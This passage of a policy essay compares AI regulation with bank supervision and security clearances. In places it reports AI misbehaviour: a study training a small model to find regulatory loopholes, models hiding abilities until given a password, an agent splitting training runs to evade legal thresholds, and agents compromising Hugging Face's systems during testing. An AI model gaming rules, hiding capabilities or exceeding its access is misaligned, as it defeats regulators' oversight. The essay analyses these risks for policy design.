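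Standards also lose part of their cost advantage when officials have to apply them before anything goes wrong. A duty of care is cheap to run partly because most careful conduct never reaches a court. To avoid waiting for a catastrophe to settle what "reasonable" means, the FRONTIER Act would have verifiers judge the largest developers' precautions at least every six months. Somebody would have to pay for those investigations even when there is no dispute.

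Kaplow also emphasised that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires. This advantage of rules is large for drivers and small businesses, but smaller for frontier developers, who can afford to ask good lawyers what a standard probably means. Clear wording is also most useful to a company that wants to know exactly how little it must do to comply. In a later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), Kaplow observed that complicated law may be unavoidable where people find ways around simple rules.

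His separation of complexity from timing is useful here because it answers the common complaint that rules are crude. A rule can be as detailed as its writers like, and officials can apply a standard crudely. The limit of 6 blocks B's safe model because officials cannot tell B's genuine 8 from a 12 that another company has disguised as an 8. Replacing the limit with a ban on "unreasonable risk" would not help B if officials still could not tell the two apart. A standard lets officials use information that arrives after the law is written, but they still need audits, whistleblowers or a developer's own evidence to get that information.

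### Cheaper compliance

AI may lower these costs. O'Keefe and Frazier, who generally disagree about how much to regulate AI, both expect it to take over much of the work of compliance. AI systems could test other models for dangerous behaviour, watch for security incidents, write the reports the law requires and correspond with regulators. If this makes strict rules cheap to follow, honest developers will lose less by having to follow rules written for dishonest ones.

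Automating paperwork would reduce only some of the burden. A rule that made every developer wait six months before publishing a model's weights would still delay publication by six months. Developer B's largest loss in the model comes from the blocked release, and automating paperwork would not recover that loss.

O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that some laws should take effect only once AI can do most of the work of complying with them. In their example, a law on exporting dangerous model weights would begin one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that a suitable automated test existed. The test would have to identify the models covered by the law, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1% each, and cost no more than $10,000 per model. Most of these requirements can be checked, but the Secretary would make the determination "in their reasonable discretion", so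 a Secretary who wanted to protect the industry could keep deciding that the test wasn't good enough. The law might also take effect too late, as they acknowledge, if dangerous models arrived before a suitable test.

An accuracy of 99% could also be misleading. Suppose the test correctly identifies 99 of 100 dangerous models whose developers have done nothing to fool it. A developer with its own copy of the test could keep adjusting a dangerous model and retesting it, at $10,000 a time, until the test missed it. O'Keefe and Frazier warn that someone could also use such a test to train a model to be better at engineering pathogens. They want to deny legal protection to companies that manipulate automated compliance tools or give them misleading information. The regulator could detect this more easily if it kept some tests secret and ran them itself.

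Automation could help officials more directly by making tests easier to vary. An inspector who can ask a model only 200 questions has to choose them carefully, and developers may guess them. If AI wrote and marked the questions, the inspector could ask 100,000 in different formats and languages. That would probably reduce g for many kinds of manipulation, though not when a model has been trained to hide an ability until it sees a password.

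### Cheaper loopholes

The same technology can search legal texts for gaps. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated settings governed by written rules. They based 32 of them on real regulations, including a US rule on share trading by company insiders, and removed the amendments that later closed known loopholes. They then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small Chinese model, to write plans that scored well under the remaining rules, without ever telling it to look for loopholes.

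A second AI model turned each plan into actions in the simulation and calculated the result. Whenever a plan succeeded by exploiting a loophole, the system wrote a patch that banned it, and plans that broke a patch earned nothing. By the end, the model had rediscovered 61.25% of the historical loopholes. About nine in ten of the strategies it found matched one of them. It also found some that matched reforms people had proposed but not enacted.

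Training made less difference than the headline result suggests, because sampling many plans from the untrained model found 53.75% of the loopholes. Qwen's original training data may also have included some of these famous cases, although Liu and colleagues added 20 settings with invented loopholes and 20 in fictional worlds partly to address this. And the plans only had to work in a simulation, where no bank had to cooperate and no judge could object. Still, a regulator should worry that a small model could find so many loopholes, because frontier developers can use much better models.

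Each patch closed an obvious loophole and pushed the model towards subtler strategies, and the rules never became secure. Something similar happens in tax law, but this happened faster than any legislature could match. Existing safeguards helped little because models tended to refuse only openly harmful requests, and a request to get the best result under the rules looks innocent.

Regulators can run the same search before they publish a rule, and Liu and colleagues suggest using it to find weaknesses. That should catch many of the simplest mistakes. But the regulator has to close every serious gap through a slow public process, whereas a company needs to find only one and can keep it secret. Companies also have more information about their own systems than the regulator's AI has. So AI will probably increase g for rules with fixed wording unless officials also get better access to the models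 and logs behind the reported figures.

Automated loophole-finding also makes a company's intentions less informative. A manager might honestly ask an AI agent to meet every legal requirement at the lowest cost. The agent could then split up a training run so that no part crosses a legal threshold, without anyone at the company wanting to evade the law or even noticing. An official who searched the managers' emails would find no bad faith, and would learn more by asking what instructions the agent had, who reviewed its plan, and what the company did once somebody pointed out the effect.

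## Bank supervision: judging the managers as well as the accounts

Bank examiners already question banks the way an AI regulator might question a developer about an agent's instructions. They read a bank's internal records, interview its staff and grade its managers. American banks must also obey rules that fill half a dozen volumes of federal regulations. Banking therefore offers evidence of what officials' judgement adds to detailed rules and how that judgement fails.

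### Why banks have supervisors as well as rules

A government might want every bank to run no more than a 1% risk of failure. Tarullo, a Harvard law professor who used to oversee bank regulation at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, explains in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* that officials could not enforce that limit directly, because nobody can observe a risk of failure the way an inspector can measure smoke from a chimney. Regulators instead set requirements for things they can observe, above all the capital a bank holds against losses. Banks with riskier assets must hold more capital.

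Banks adjust to these rules. Early international standards required banks to hold capital against a promise to lend only if the promise lasted more than a year. A longer promise of $100 million to an ordinary company required about $4 million in capital, so banks began to offer promises that lasted just under a year. Regulators later closed this gap, but Tarullo has heard that some banks now offer "uncommitted" credit lines and assure customers informally that they will honour them. Banks don't formally report these lines, so regulators need somebody inside the bank to spot them.

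Tarullo thinks the main purpose of supervision today is to stop banks from undermining the level of safety the rules were meant to achieve. Dealing with the banks that do this should cost less than tightening the rules for every bank in advance. The same approach would have helped Developer B, whose safe model failed a limit the regulator had tightened because of Developer A. But Tarullo thinks supervisors should not use their influence to raise requirements the rules have already set.

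### How examiners rate a bank

US law generally requires a full on-site examination of each bank at least once every 12 months, according to Independent Banker's *Comment Letter to the Fed and FDIC on RFI Concerning CAMELS Ratings*. Permanent teams of supervisors also oversee the largest banks. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight most important banking groups.

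Examiners rate a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on six things: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (the ability to pay out cash when it is due) and sensitivity to market risk. The initials give the system its name, CAMELS. Examiners then give the bank a composite rating. Under the Federal Reserve's *Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System* (1996), management gets "special consideration" in the composite, which is not an average of the six ratings. FFIEC (2026), the council through which American bank regulators coordinate their examinations, analysed ratings from 2000 to 2025. This analysis suggested that management influenced the composite more than any other component, particularly in recent years.

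The management rating covers matters such as internal controls, pay, compliance with the law and whether one person dominates the board. It covers candour only indirectly, through the reliability of the bank's reports to regulators and its "responsiveness to recommendations from auditors and supervisory authorities". Willingness is explicit in the definitions of the composite ratings. A bank rated 2 has only moderate weaknesses, which its managers are able and willing to correct. The managers of a bank rated 3 may lack "the ability or willingness" to deal with its weaknesses in time.

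The word "or" lets examiners avoid deciding whether managers were unable or unwilling to fix a problem. Suppose examiners ask two banks to repair a faulty loan database within six months, and neither does. At one bank the engineers tried and failed, while at the other the board never discussed it. Both could receive a 3 for management. Examiners can easily defend that rating because the missed deadline is on record, but no one could tell from the rating alone which bank's next report to doubt.

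### What a poor rating costs

A bank with a low rating pays more for deposit insurance and may need permission to change its directors or senior managers. Regulators can also delay a merger because of concerns about a bank's "managerial resources", and Tarullo observes that banks fix problems much more diligently when they want a merger approved. A commercial bank can belong to the same group as an investment bank only if it is "well managed", which requires a composite rating of 1 or 2 and at least a satisfactory rating for management. A bank can therefore lose a valuable deal because examiners have a low opinion of its managers, even if it has broken no rule.

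FFIEC cites research from 2017 in which banks that examiners had downgraded later increased their lending much more slowly than other banks. The researchers tried to account for other differences between the banks, but a downgraded bank may also have had good reasons to lend less.

Ratings are confidential. This helps a bank admit a problem without frightening its depositors, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether examiners have treated similar banks alike.

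### Findings a bank must fix

Examiners don't have to wait for the annual rating to raise a problem. If a bank's plans ignore the chance that many depositors will withdraw their money at the same time, examiners can issue a finding, usually called a "matter requiring attention", and expect the bank to correct the problem by a certain date. A bank that ignores a finding risks a lower rating or formal enforcement, even though the finding is not a court order.

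That threat took a long time to become credible. In the 1860s Congress created the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) to supervise national banks. At first its main sanction was to close a bank, and it often let breaches pass because closure would have harmed the local economy too much. In 1966 Congress allowed regulators to issue cease-and-desist orders and remove bank officials, and in 1978 it allowed them to impose fines. An AI regulator that could only revoke a developer's licence would face the same problem the OCC did, and developers would know that it might let breaches pass.

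### Fitness tests for senior managers

British regulators judge candour more directly than examiners using CAMELS do. Anyone who takes a senior position at a bank needs approval from the regulators, who must be satisfied that the person is fit and proper. The Financial Conduct Authority's criteria include honesty, competence and financial soundness. Under its guidance, it also considers whether the person has been candid and truthful with regulators in the past, and whether they show that they are ready and willing to comply.

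The case of Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, shows how a regulator can judge a manager. In 2019 Barclays told the Financial Conduct Authority in a letter that Staley did not have a close relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Staley had approved the letter, but his emails to Epstein suggested otherwise. In 2023 the Authority fined him and banned him from senior positions in finance for recklessly approving a misleading statement. An independent tribunal upheld the ban in 2025 but reduced the fine.

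This judgement about integrity concerned one document, one person who had approved it and a set of emails that a tribunal could read, so nobody had to decide what a whole company intended. The process took almost six years. A regulator could therefore use one like it to decide who may run a frontier developer, but not whether to believe a developer's assurance during an emergency.

British banks must also ask a candidate's employers from the previous six years for references that cover misconduct. A similar rule for AI would deal with one of the difficulties in Developer A's case. If the managers who hid A's incident had moved to B, B would have learned about it from their references, and A's new managers would carry less of the blame.

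### Whether examiners judge well

The FFIEC cites a 2025 study by Correia and colleagues, who found that supervisory ratings were more informative about bank failures than balance sheets alone. Examiners evidently learn something not in the accounts. But they also see confidential figures about individual loans, so the study doesn't show that their opinion of the managers made the ratings more informative.

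The best evidence on consistency comes from banks that have two sets of examiners. State and federal officials take turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a schedule fixed in advance, using the same CAMELS scale. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) compared the two sets of ratings for the same banks. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who tended to raise the ratings again at the next examination. Because the schedule determined who examined a bank and when, the difference is unlikely to reflect changes in the banks.

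The lenient state ratings were probably too generous, because in states whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid government aid on time. Agarwal and his co-authors attribute the gap partly to state officials giving more weight to local economic conditions. An examiner may honestly worry that a downgrade will reduce lending in a struggling town, but if that worry affects the rating, the rating depends on something other than the bank's safety. Anyone who proposes a good-faith rating for AI developers should expect at least as much disagreement, because CAMELS examiners disagreed even with detailed accounts and decades of practice.

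Inconsistent supervision can still be useful. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get extra attention from supervisors, so a bank may get more attention than a similar bank in another district. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) used this difference in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*. The banks that got more of supervisors' time had less risky loans and were less sensitive to industry downturns, but did not grow more slowly or earn less.

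A natural experiment provides stronger evidence of cause and effect. In 1983 a regional office that supervised savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans, moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of its supervisory staff did not move with it, and examinations became less frequent, although the rules stayed the same. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) found that the associations this office oversaw then took more risks than similar ones elsewhere, and that their failures were more costly.

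Both studies measured the effect of supervision as a whole. Examiners may have reduced risk by finding bad loans or by making managers expect questions, without ever judging anyone's character correctly. The studies are good evidence for placing an AI regulator's staff inside companies, but much weaker evidence for letting those staff grade a company's good faith.

### What supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank

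Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies, and its assets grew from $71 billion to $211 billion from the end of 2019 to the end of 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bond sales. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

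That April the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. When the bank failed, it had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had issued six of these in late 2021 about the bank's preparations for a shortage of cash, yet they kept rating its liquidity as satisfactory. They rated its management as satisfactory until August 2022 and did not issue a finding about interest-rate risk until that November. When the bank collapsed, they had been drafting an informal enforcement agreement for seven months.

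The managers had given examiners grounds for suspicion. In April 2022, when the bank's own model showed too much exposure to interest rates, they changed its assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits. The measured risk fell, although the bank still held the same bonds. The managers may have believed the new assumption, but Barr's review found it poorly supported. Examiners could ask for the evidence behind it without deciding whether the managers were honest.

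Barr concluded that supervisors had been slow to see how vulnerable the bank was, and slow to force it to act once they did. He partly blamed a policy change under his predecessor that had led staff to collect more evidence before drawing conclusions. Barr was not a neutral judge of his predecessor, and Tarullo points out that the shortcomings at this bank, and at two others that failed that spring, lasted for years under officials appointed by presidents of both parties.

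Tarullo suspects a more general problem. An agency's leaders can't easily tell whether an examiner inside a bank is doing good work, and Congress and the public can see even less. The leaders therefore try to direct examiners more closely, which can discourage examiners from using their judgement at all. He thinks AI may eventually be the best remedy, although he admits the idea may at first seem fanciful.

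Silicon Valley Bank's examiners were late to notice that its managers were weak, and then did too little about it. A regulator that judges managers therefore also needs deadlines for acting on its conclusions.

### American regulators narrow what counts

Since 2025, regulators appointed by President Trump have been limiting what examiners can hold against a bank. They began with "reputation risk", the risk that bad publicity will hurt a bank. The Federal Reserve dropped it from examinations in June 2025. In April 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted a rule against penalising a bank for anything that might harm "public perception" of it without clearly affecting its condition. The rule took effect on 9 June, according to Goodwin's *FDIC and OCC Issue Final Rule Prohibiting Use of Reputation Risk* (2026).

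The rule also forbids the two agencies from pressing banks to close customers' accounts on these grounds, according to their joint release, *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prohibit Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026). Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule* (2026) explains that the rule carries out a presidential order against "debanking", the refusal of banking services because of a customer's politics or religion. The concern is that an official who dislikes a lawful business can describe it as a risk to the bank's reputation. The agencies also argued that reputation risk does not predict bank failures and that there is no clear evidence that supervising it prevented losses, according to Winthrop's *OCC and FDIC Codify the Prohibition on the Use of Reputation Risk*.

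A regulator loses little evidence of candour when it stops considering reputation risk, because a bank's popularity is almost no guide to whether its managers are honest. The later changes matter more. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC adopted a rule on examiners' findings, summarised in the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026). Examiners can now issue a binding finding only if a bank has broken a banking law, or if an imprudent practice has materially harmed its finances, could reasonably be expected to do so, or threatens the deposit insurance fund. They can mention lesser weaknesses as "supervisory observations", which the bank is free to ignore. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

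A manager who lies in a required report would still be breaking the law. But if a manager answers questions slowly and incompletely, examiners may only be able to make an observation.

FFIEC's May 2026 proposal would change CAMELS in the same direction. It would end the special consideration for management and remove responsiveness to supervisors from the list of factors. Examiners would generally give management a 3 or worse for weak risk controls only if these created "material financial risk". FFIEC expected this to let banks spend less effort on paperwork, though it conceded that ratings might become less informative. On 4 December FFIEC (2026) recommended a final version that keeps the system's basic structure, but it did not specify in its announcement which of the proposed deletions remained. The OCC's examiners will use the old system until the agency adopts the changes itself, according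 to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

### Whether the narrower approach is safer

Both sides of the debate over judging managers can cite the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. In their rule on examiners' findings (OCC, 2026), the OCC and the FDIC give it as a reason to concentrate on material financial risks. The bank's examiners spread their attention over 31 findings, and raised the one about interest rates only four months before the bank failed. But most of the early warnings were about weak management and poor planning. In *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, Rossi (2026) argues that reducing scrutiny of management would make regulators miss clear signs of trouble.

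FFIEC's proposal asked whether examiners should only rarely rate management as less than satisfactory when all the other ratings are satisfactory. At Silicon Valley Bank in August 2022, the low management rating proved right, while the satisfactory ratings for capital and liquidity proved badly wrong. One failure can't settle the matter, since examiners may also have criticised many managers whose banks were safe. Even so, a rule that made such ratings rare would have removed the warning about management without correcting the other ratings.

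The new approach has not removed discretion either. Banks, credit unions and supervisors all complained that FFIEC had left "material financial risk" undefined (Campbell, 2026, *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire*). Examiners can still let leniency or hostility decide whether they call a risk material. But bias is easier to challenge, because the argument would be about the bank's finances and the August rule requires examiners to give the bank the basis for a finding.

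Campbell (2026), in *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*, reports that the Federal Reserve now considers about 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets to be well managed, a sharp increase from 2024. The share may have risen without any improvement in the banks, because a 2025 revision allowed a large bank to keep that status with one deficient rating out of three. A published rating system for AI developers could become more lenient in the same way, and the public could not easily tell whether higher ratings reflected better companies or looser standards.

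### Woods's defence of judgement

In May 2026, Sam Woods, who was about to step down as head of Britain's prudential regulator, defended the opposite approach. In *Clinical supervision*, Woods (2026) compares a supervisor to a doctor, who asks questions, forms a hypothesis and revises it as test results arrive, rather than relying on a checklist. Woods thinks banks, like patients, will report problems early if they trust the person examining them. Like a public health official, a supervisor must also protect everyone else from contagion. He cites research estimating that a financial crisis costs, on average, around 43% of a year's national output, even when governments manage it well.

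Comparing banks to patients is a little too generous to banks, because most patients want to get better, whereas a bank's managers may earn large bonuses while its condition gets worse. A bank that expects only sympathy for the problems it reports has little reason to fix them, so supervisors have to reward candour without excusing the conduct a bank discloses.

Woods does not want supervisors to replace rules. He says supervisors with enough power might in theory need no rulebook, but then banks would not know what to expect, different supervisors would treat them differently, and Parliament could hardly hold anyone to account. He calls rules a "vital safeguard" against lapses in judgement and acknowledges that close contact with banks creates an unusually high risk of capture. British experience also taught him that informal influence has limits. In the 1920s the Governor of the Bank of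 England wanted two large banks to sell overseas businesses he considered dangerous, but he had no power to force them.

Woods and the American agencies disagree more about what to do before a danger shows up in the accounts than about rules. Woods would let supervisors act on their diagnosis of a weakness, while the agencies would require a plausible route from that weakness to material financial harm. The agencies' test is workable for banks because supervisors can usually trace such a route, for instance from a rise in interest rates to a loss on bonds.

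### Wills's case for supervising AI developers

Wills's proposal to supervise frontier AI developers starts from bank supervision. The longer paper behind it, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, sets three conditions that supervision must meet in any industry: no other kind of regulation could achieve its aim, the aim matters more than the dangers of giving officials discretion, and supervision can achieve that aim. Wills thinks supervision of frontier AI meets all three.

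Wills would have supervisors start by collecting information, building up expertise and helping good safety practices spread among developers. They would avoid rigid rules until they understood the technology better, but intervene more firmly if they found serious risks or wrongdoing. They might also delay the release of a new capability, for example to give the institutions it threatened time to prepare. Wills accepts that supervisors could act arbitrarily, obstruct useful inventions or become a target for hackers, and that their remit might grow until it distracted them from the worst dangers.

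Later advocates go further and want AI supervision to be continuous and dedicated, as it is for the biggest banks. Continuous supervision would involve regular data and meetings, with occasional deep investigations. Dedicated supervision would give each developer its own team, which would come to know its systems and people well. Supervisors would normally start by reviewing the developer's own procedures for finding risks, then investigate further if something looked wrong, for example by repeating a safety test that gave a surprising result. They would not need to be permanently based at the company, but they should examine model weights there instead of taking copies away.

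The case for continuous supervision is strong because some of the worst risks arise between releases. OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems during testing, and an inspector who visited only before product launches might have arrived months too late. Permanent supervisors could have asked about the unauthorised traffic in May, though they might also have missed its significance, as OpenAI's own engineers did.

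This is affordable because there are few developers. Assigning twenty supervisors to each of eight developers would take 160 people. At $500,000 each per year, they would cost $80 million, which the companies could cover through fees, as national banks do for the OCC. Finding 160 people with the right skills would be harder than paying for them.

### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Tarullo gives two reasons why banks need supervisors on the inside, and both apply to AI. The first is that outsiders can't judge the quality of a bank's loans from its balance sheet, just as they can't judge a model's dangers from its safety documents. The second is that a bank can move money quickly into a risky new business, much as a developer can switch its chips to a different training run overnight. In both industries, the people in charge would also bear only a small part of the harm from a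 disaster.

But bank supervisors have agreed measures, such as capital, which they know how to count even if they may argue about whether a bank has enough. AI supervisors have no accepted unit of catastrophic risk. If Congress copied the new banking rule and let them act only on "material" catastrophic risk, a developer could answer almost any concern by saying that nobody had shown the risk to be material. If Congress left the threshold out, supervisors would have to rely more on their impressions of the company, which are the part of bank supervision least supported by evidence.

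Banks also fail often enough for researchers to check examiners' ratings against later bank failures. AI supervisors have no such record, but they might predict smaller events, such as whether a developer will fix a fault on time or whether a search of its logs will turn up unreported incidents. After a few years, researchers could see whose predictions had been accurate, at least where little money was at stake.

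The most important difference may be that AI developers have nothing like bank capital. A bank with capital equal to 10% of its assets can lose 8% of those assets and still repay its depositors, so a supervisor who trusted the wrong managers has some room for error. American law also requires supervisors to take certain steps as a bank's capital falls, whatever they think of its managers. If those steps fail, officials can close the bank and pay its insured depositors. An AI developer has no reserve that can absorb the harm from a stolen or escaped model, and no measure that reliably falls as the danger grows.

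The nearest equivalent to bank capital may be spare safeguards. A regulator could require a developer's containment to hold even if any one layer failed, and test this by switching a layer off. It could also require supervisors to order a pause whenever two layers failed at once, even at a developer they trusted. These rules would give supervisors some of the protection against their own mistakes that capital gives bank supervisors, but only for the kinds of escape that somebody had thought to test.

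## Security clearances: judging trustworthiness case by case

Officials who grant security clearances have less evidence than bank examiners, who can compare their opinion of a bank's managers with its accounts. This is because a disloyal employee can look just like a loyal one until secrets have been leaked. The United States judges the trustworthiness of millions of people, using published criteria that explicitly cover honesty.

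### From application to decision

People can apply for a clearance only if a government agency, or a company that already does classified work, sponsors them for a job that requires one. Applicants fill in a long questionnaire about their homes, jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. Investigators check the answers against records and, for the highest clearances, interview the applicant and people who know them. An adjudicator, an official trained to decide whether to grant clearances, then reads the file.

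Adjudicators in every agency use the same criteria, the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), which the Director of National Intelligence issued as Security Executive Agent Directive 4. The guidelines cover thirteen subjects: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, preference for a foreign country, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology. Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that can reduce it. For example, debts count against an applicant, but less so if they came from a divorce or a lost job and the applicant dealt with them responsibly.

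Under the "whole-person concept", adjudicators consider everything reliable that they know about a person, good and bad, and reach what the directive calls "an overall common sense judgment" rather than adding up points. Nine factors guide this judgment, including how serious and how recent the conduct was, why the person did it and whether it is likely to happen again. Adjudicators can refuse a clearance over one serious matter, or over several small ones that would not matter separately. The criteria therefore limit what adjudicators look at much more than how they weigh it, so two adjudicators could agree on every fact about an applicant and still reach opposite decisions.

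Adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, which in practice means against the applicant. This is hard on honest people whose circumstances raise doubts, but it makes sense if one spy can do enormous damage and the government can usually find someone else for the job.

### What adjudicators do about concealment

The guideline on personal conduct comes closest to a test of good faith. An applicant who refuses to give "full, frank, and truthful answers" is normally denied a clearance. Deliberate concealment is also a concern in itself, so an applicant can be denied for lying about a debt that an adjudicator would have excused.

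Under this guideline, Developer A's managers would have earned credit if they had corrected the record before anyone confronted them, but the regulator learned of the incident from someone else. A could still point to the time that has passed and to any changes it has made since, and an adjudicator would have to consider both.

One of the mitigating conditions would be too lenient for companies. Adjudicators can excuse concealment that resulted from a lawyer's advice, if the person cooperated fully once they learned they had to. Lawyers advise frontier developers on almost everything they file, so a regulator that copied this condition could end up excusing nearly every company at least once.

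### Continuous vetting and appeal

The government used to reinvestigate clearance holders every five or ten years. It now relies increasingly on continuous vetting, in which computers search criminal, financial and other records and alert officials to changes. Clearance holders must also report certain events themselves, such as some foreign travel. When a concern arises, adjudicators consider whether the person volunteered the information and answered questions truthfully. They can let the person keep the clearance with a warning, or with conditions that make the risk manageable, instead of revoking it.

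Under a 1995 presidential order, people who lose a clearance normally receive written reasons and the documents behind them, as far as secrecy allows. They can reply, appear in person, bring a lawyer at their own expense and appeal to a panel of at least three people, most of them from outside the security field. An agency head can deny any of these procedures by personally certifying that providing it would damage national security. The 2017 directive creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

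Employees of government contractors can get a hearing before an administrative judge, and the Pentagon has long published these judges' decisions without the applicants' names. Outsiders can therefore check whether the judges treat similar applicants alike, which they cannot do with the confidential ratings given to banks.

### How the government clears a company

A company needs its own clearance before it can handle classified material on its premises. It must be organised under American law, need the access for government work and have a record of integrity and lawful conduct in business. Its most senior managers and the people responsible for its security must also hold personal clearances. Officials therefore mostly judge the few people who run the company, which avoids much of the difficulty of deciding what a whole company intends.

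The company must also disclose foreign owners, lenders and directors. If a foreign investor holds a small stake, the board may only have to pass a resolution to keep that investor away from classified work. If a foreign company owns most of the shares, the government may require a proxy agreement, under which American citizens with clearances and no ties to the owner vote the shares and run the business. The owner keeps the profits but gives up most of its control.

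Under such an agreement, the government doesn't have to believe the foreign owner's assurances, because the owner loses the practical means to break them. Several frontier developers have taken money from state-owned Gulf funds, so this method could apply directly to them.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Some agencies also use a polygraph, which records changes in breathing, sweating and blood pressure while someone answers questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives an example of using such a test to look for a few guilty people in a large group.

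Suppose an agency tests 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. Its examiners must decide how suspicious a result has to be before someone fails. They can set that threshold low enough to catch most of the spies or high enough to pass most of the innocent employees.

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who fail | Chance that someone who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
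| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | About 1 in 200 |
| Cautious | 2 | 8 | About 40 | About 1 in 20 |

At the sensitive threshold, only 16% of innocent people fail, but they make up nearly everyone who fails because there are 999 innocent people for every spy. At the cautious threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing everybody would be correct for 99.9%.

The example also assumes a polygraph score of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is higher than the median of 0.86 in the laboratory data that the National Research Council examined. Real spies can also prepare for the test. IT World Canada reported that silently counting backwards may be enough to change someone's physical responses.

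The National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002) concluded that the government should not rely on polygraphs to screen employees. It found that they did much better than chance, though far from perfectly, in investigations of a known event such as a crime. The Energy Department later cut its screening programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

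### Why these figures say little about eight developers

In the polygraph example, most of the people accused are honest, but that result depends on dishonesty being very rare, so it may not apply to AI developers. A test of developers' candour as accurate as the polygraph at its sensitive threshold would catch 80% of dishonest developers and wrongly fail 16% of honest ones. If one developer in a hundred were hiding something serious, a developer that failed would have about a 5% chance of being dishonest, compared with about 63% if one in four were.

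Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and eight developers are too few for a regulator to find out. Even if it eventually learned the truth about all eight, a single case would change the rate by 12.5 percentage points. The calculation also wrongly assumes that the developers are independent of one another. They compete for the same customers, so pressure to hide incidents may affect most of them at once.

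But the small number of AI developers is also a large advantage, because a regulator could examine every one in depth without screening them first. An agency with 1,606 suspects cannot investigate them all properly, which is why its false alarms do so much harm. If an AI regulator did examine every developer, a suspicion would only affect what it looked at next, so a mistaken one would do little damage.

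### What the CIA missed about Aldrich Ames

Aldrich Ames, who worked in counterintelligence at the CIA, began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, and the FBI did not arrest him until February 1994. By then he had exposed nearly all of the agency's important Soviet sources, and the Soviet authorities had executed at least ten of them.

The Senate's intelligence committee published its findings that November. Ames drank heavily and often failed to file the reports the agency required on his meetings with Soviet officials. In 1989 he paid $540,000 in cash for a house, on a salary of less than $70,000. A colleague reported his spending that year, but the inquiry into his finances stalled for long periods. Ames said his wife's family in Colombia was rich, and the agency did not check this properly.

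All of this would raise concerns under today's guidelines, which mention unexplained affluence, alcohol problems and failure to report foreign contacts. Much like Silicon Valley Bank's examiners, the CIA failed mainly by not following up. However, the clues look more obvious in hindsight than they were. Many officers drank, and a few had presumably married into money, so treating each of them as a suspect would have produced a long list.

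The decisive clue that Aldrich Ames was spying for Moscow was in his bank records. In 1992 Sandy Grimes, a CIA officer, noticed that Ames had repeatedly deposited thousands of dollars soon after having lunch with a Soviet diplomat. An AI regulator could similarly check a developer's incident reports against its logs. It would probably learn more this way than by asking managers whether they had been honest.

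### Why courts rarely review the merits

Courts almost never decide whether an agency was right to refuse someone a clearance, mainly because of the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*. Thomas Egan lost his job at a naval facility after the Navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal record. The Navy had given him a chance to respond before refusing. A federal appeals court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, could consider whether the refusal was justified.

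The Supreme Court held that the Board had no authority to do so. It reasoned that a clearance decision is a prediction of how someone might behave under pressure, and that outsiders without the relevant expertise cannot judge how much risk an agency should accept. Nobody has a right to a clearance, so the government does not have to prove that an applicant is dangerous.

Egan's case concerned the powers that Congress had given to one administrative board, but lower courts have applied the ruling much more broadly. *Executive Overreach and the Rule of Law in Trump II*, from a *Stanford Law Review* symposium, describes the *Egan* opinion as "frequently misunderstood". In 2024 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected a suit by Jason Lee, who had lost his FBI clearance and then his job after failing three polygraph tests. Lee said the real reasons were his race, national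 origin and protected speech. Judge Katsas wrote in *Jason Lee v. Merrick Garland* that *Egan* prevented the court from reviewing even these constitutional claims.

Lee's case shows a weakness in the argument from expertise, because the FBI's experts had relied on the polygraph, which the National Research Council considered too inaccurate for screening. Under the 2017 guidelines, adjudicators may not act against someone solely because an examiner reads a polygraph chart as deceptive. They need other significant information, but a court barred from reviewing the merits cannot check whether they had any.

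Courts can still review the methods an agency uses. The D.C. Circuit explained in a 1993 case that even if the President had unlimited power to choose who sees secrets, agents could not search employees' homes without a warrant to inform that choice. In 2012 the same court allowed a claim that an FBI employee had started a clearance review by knowingly reporting false information.

### Lawyers who lost their clearances

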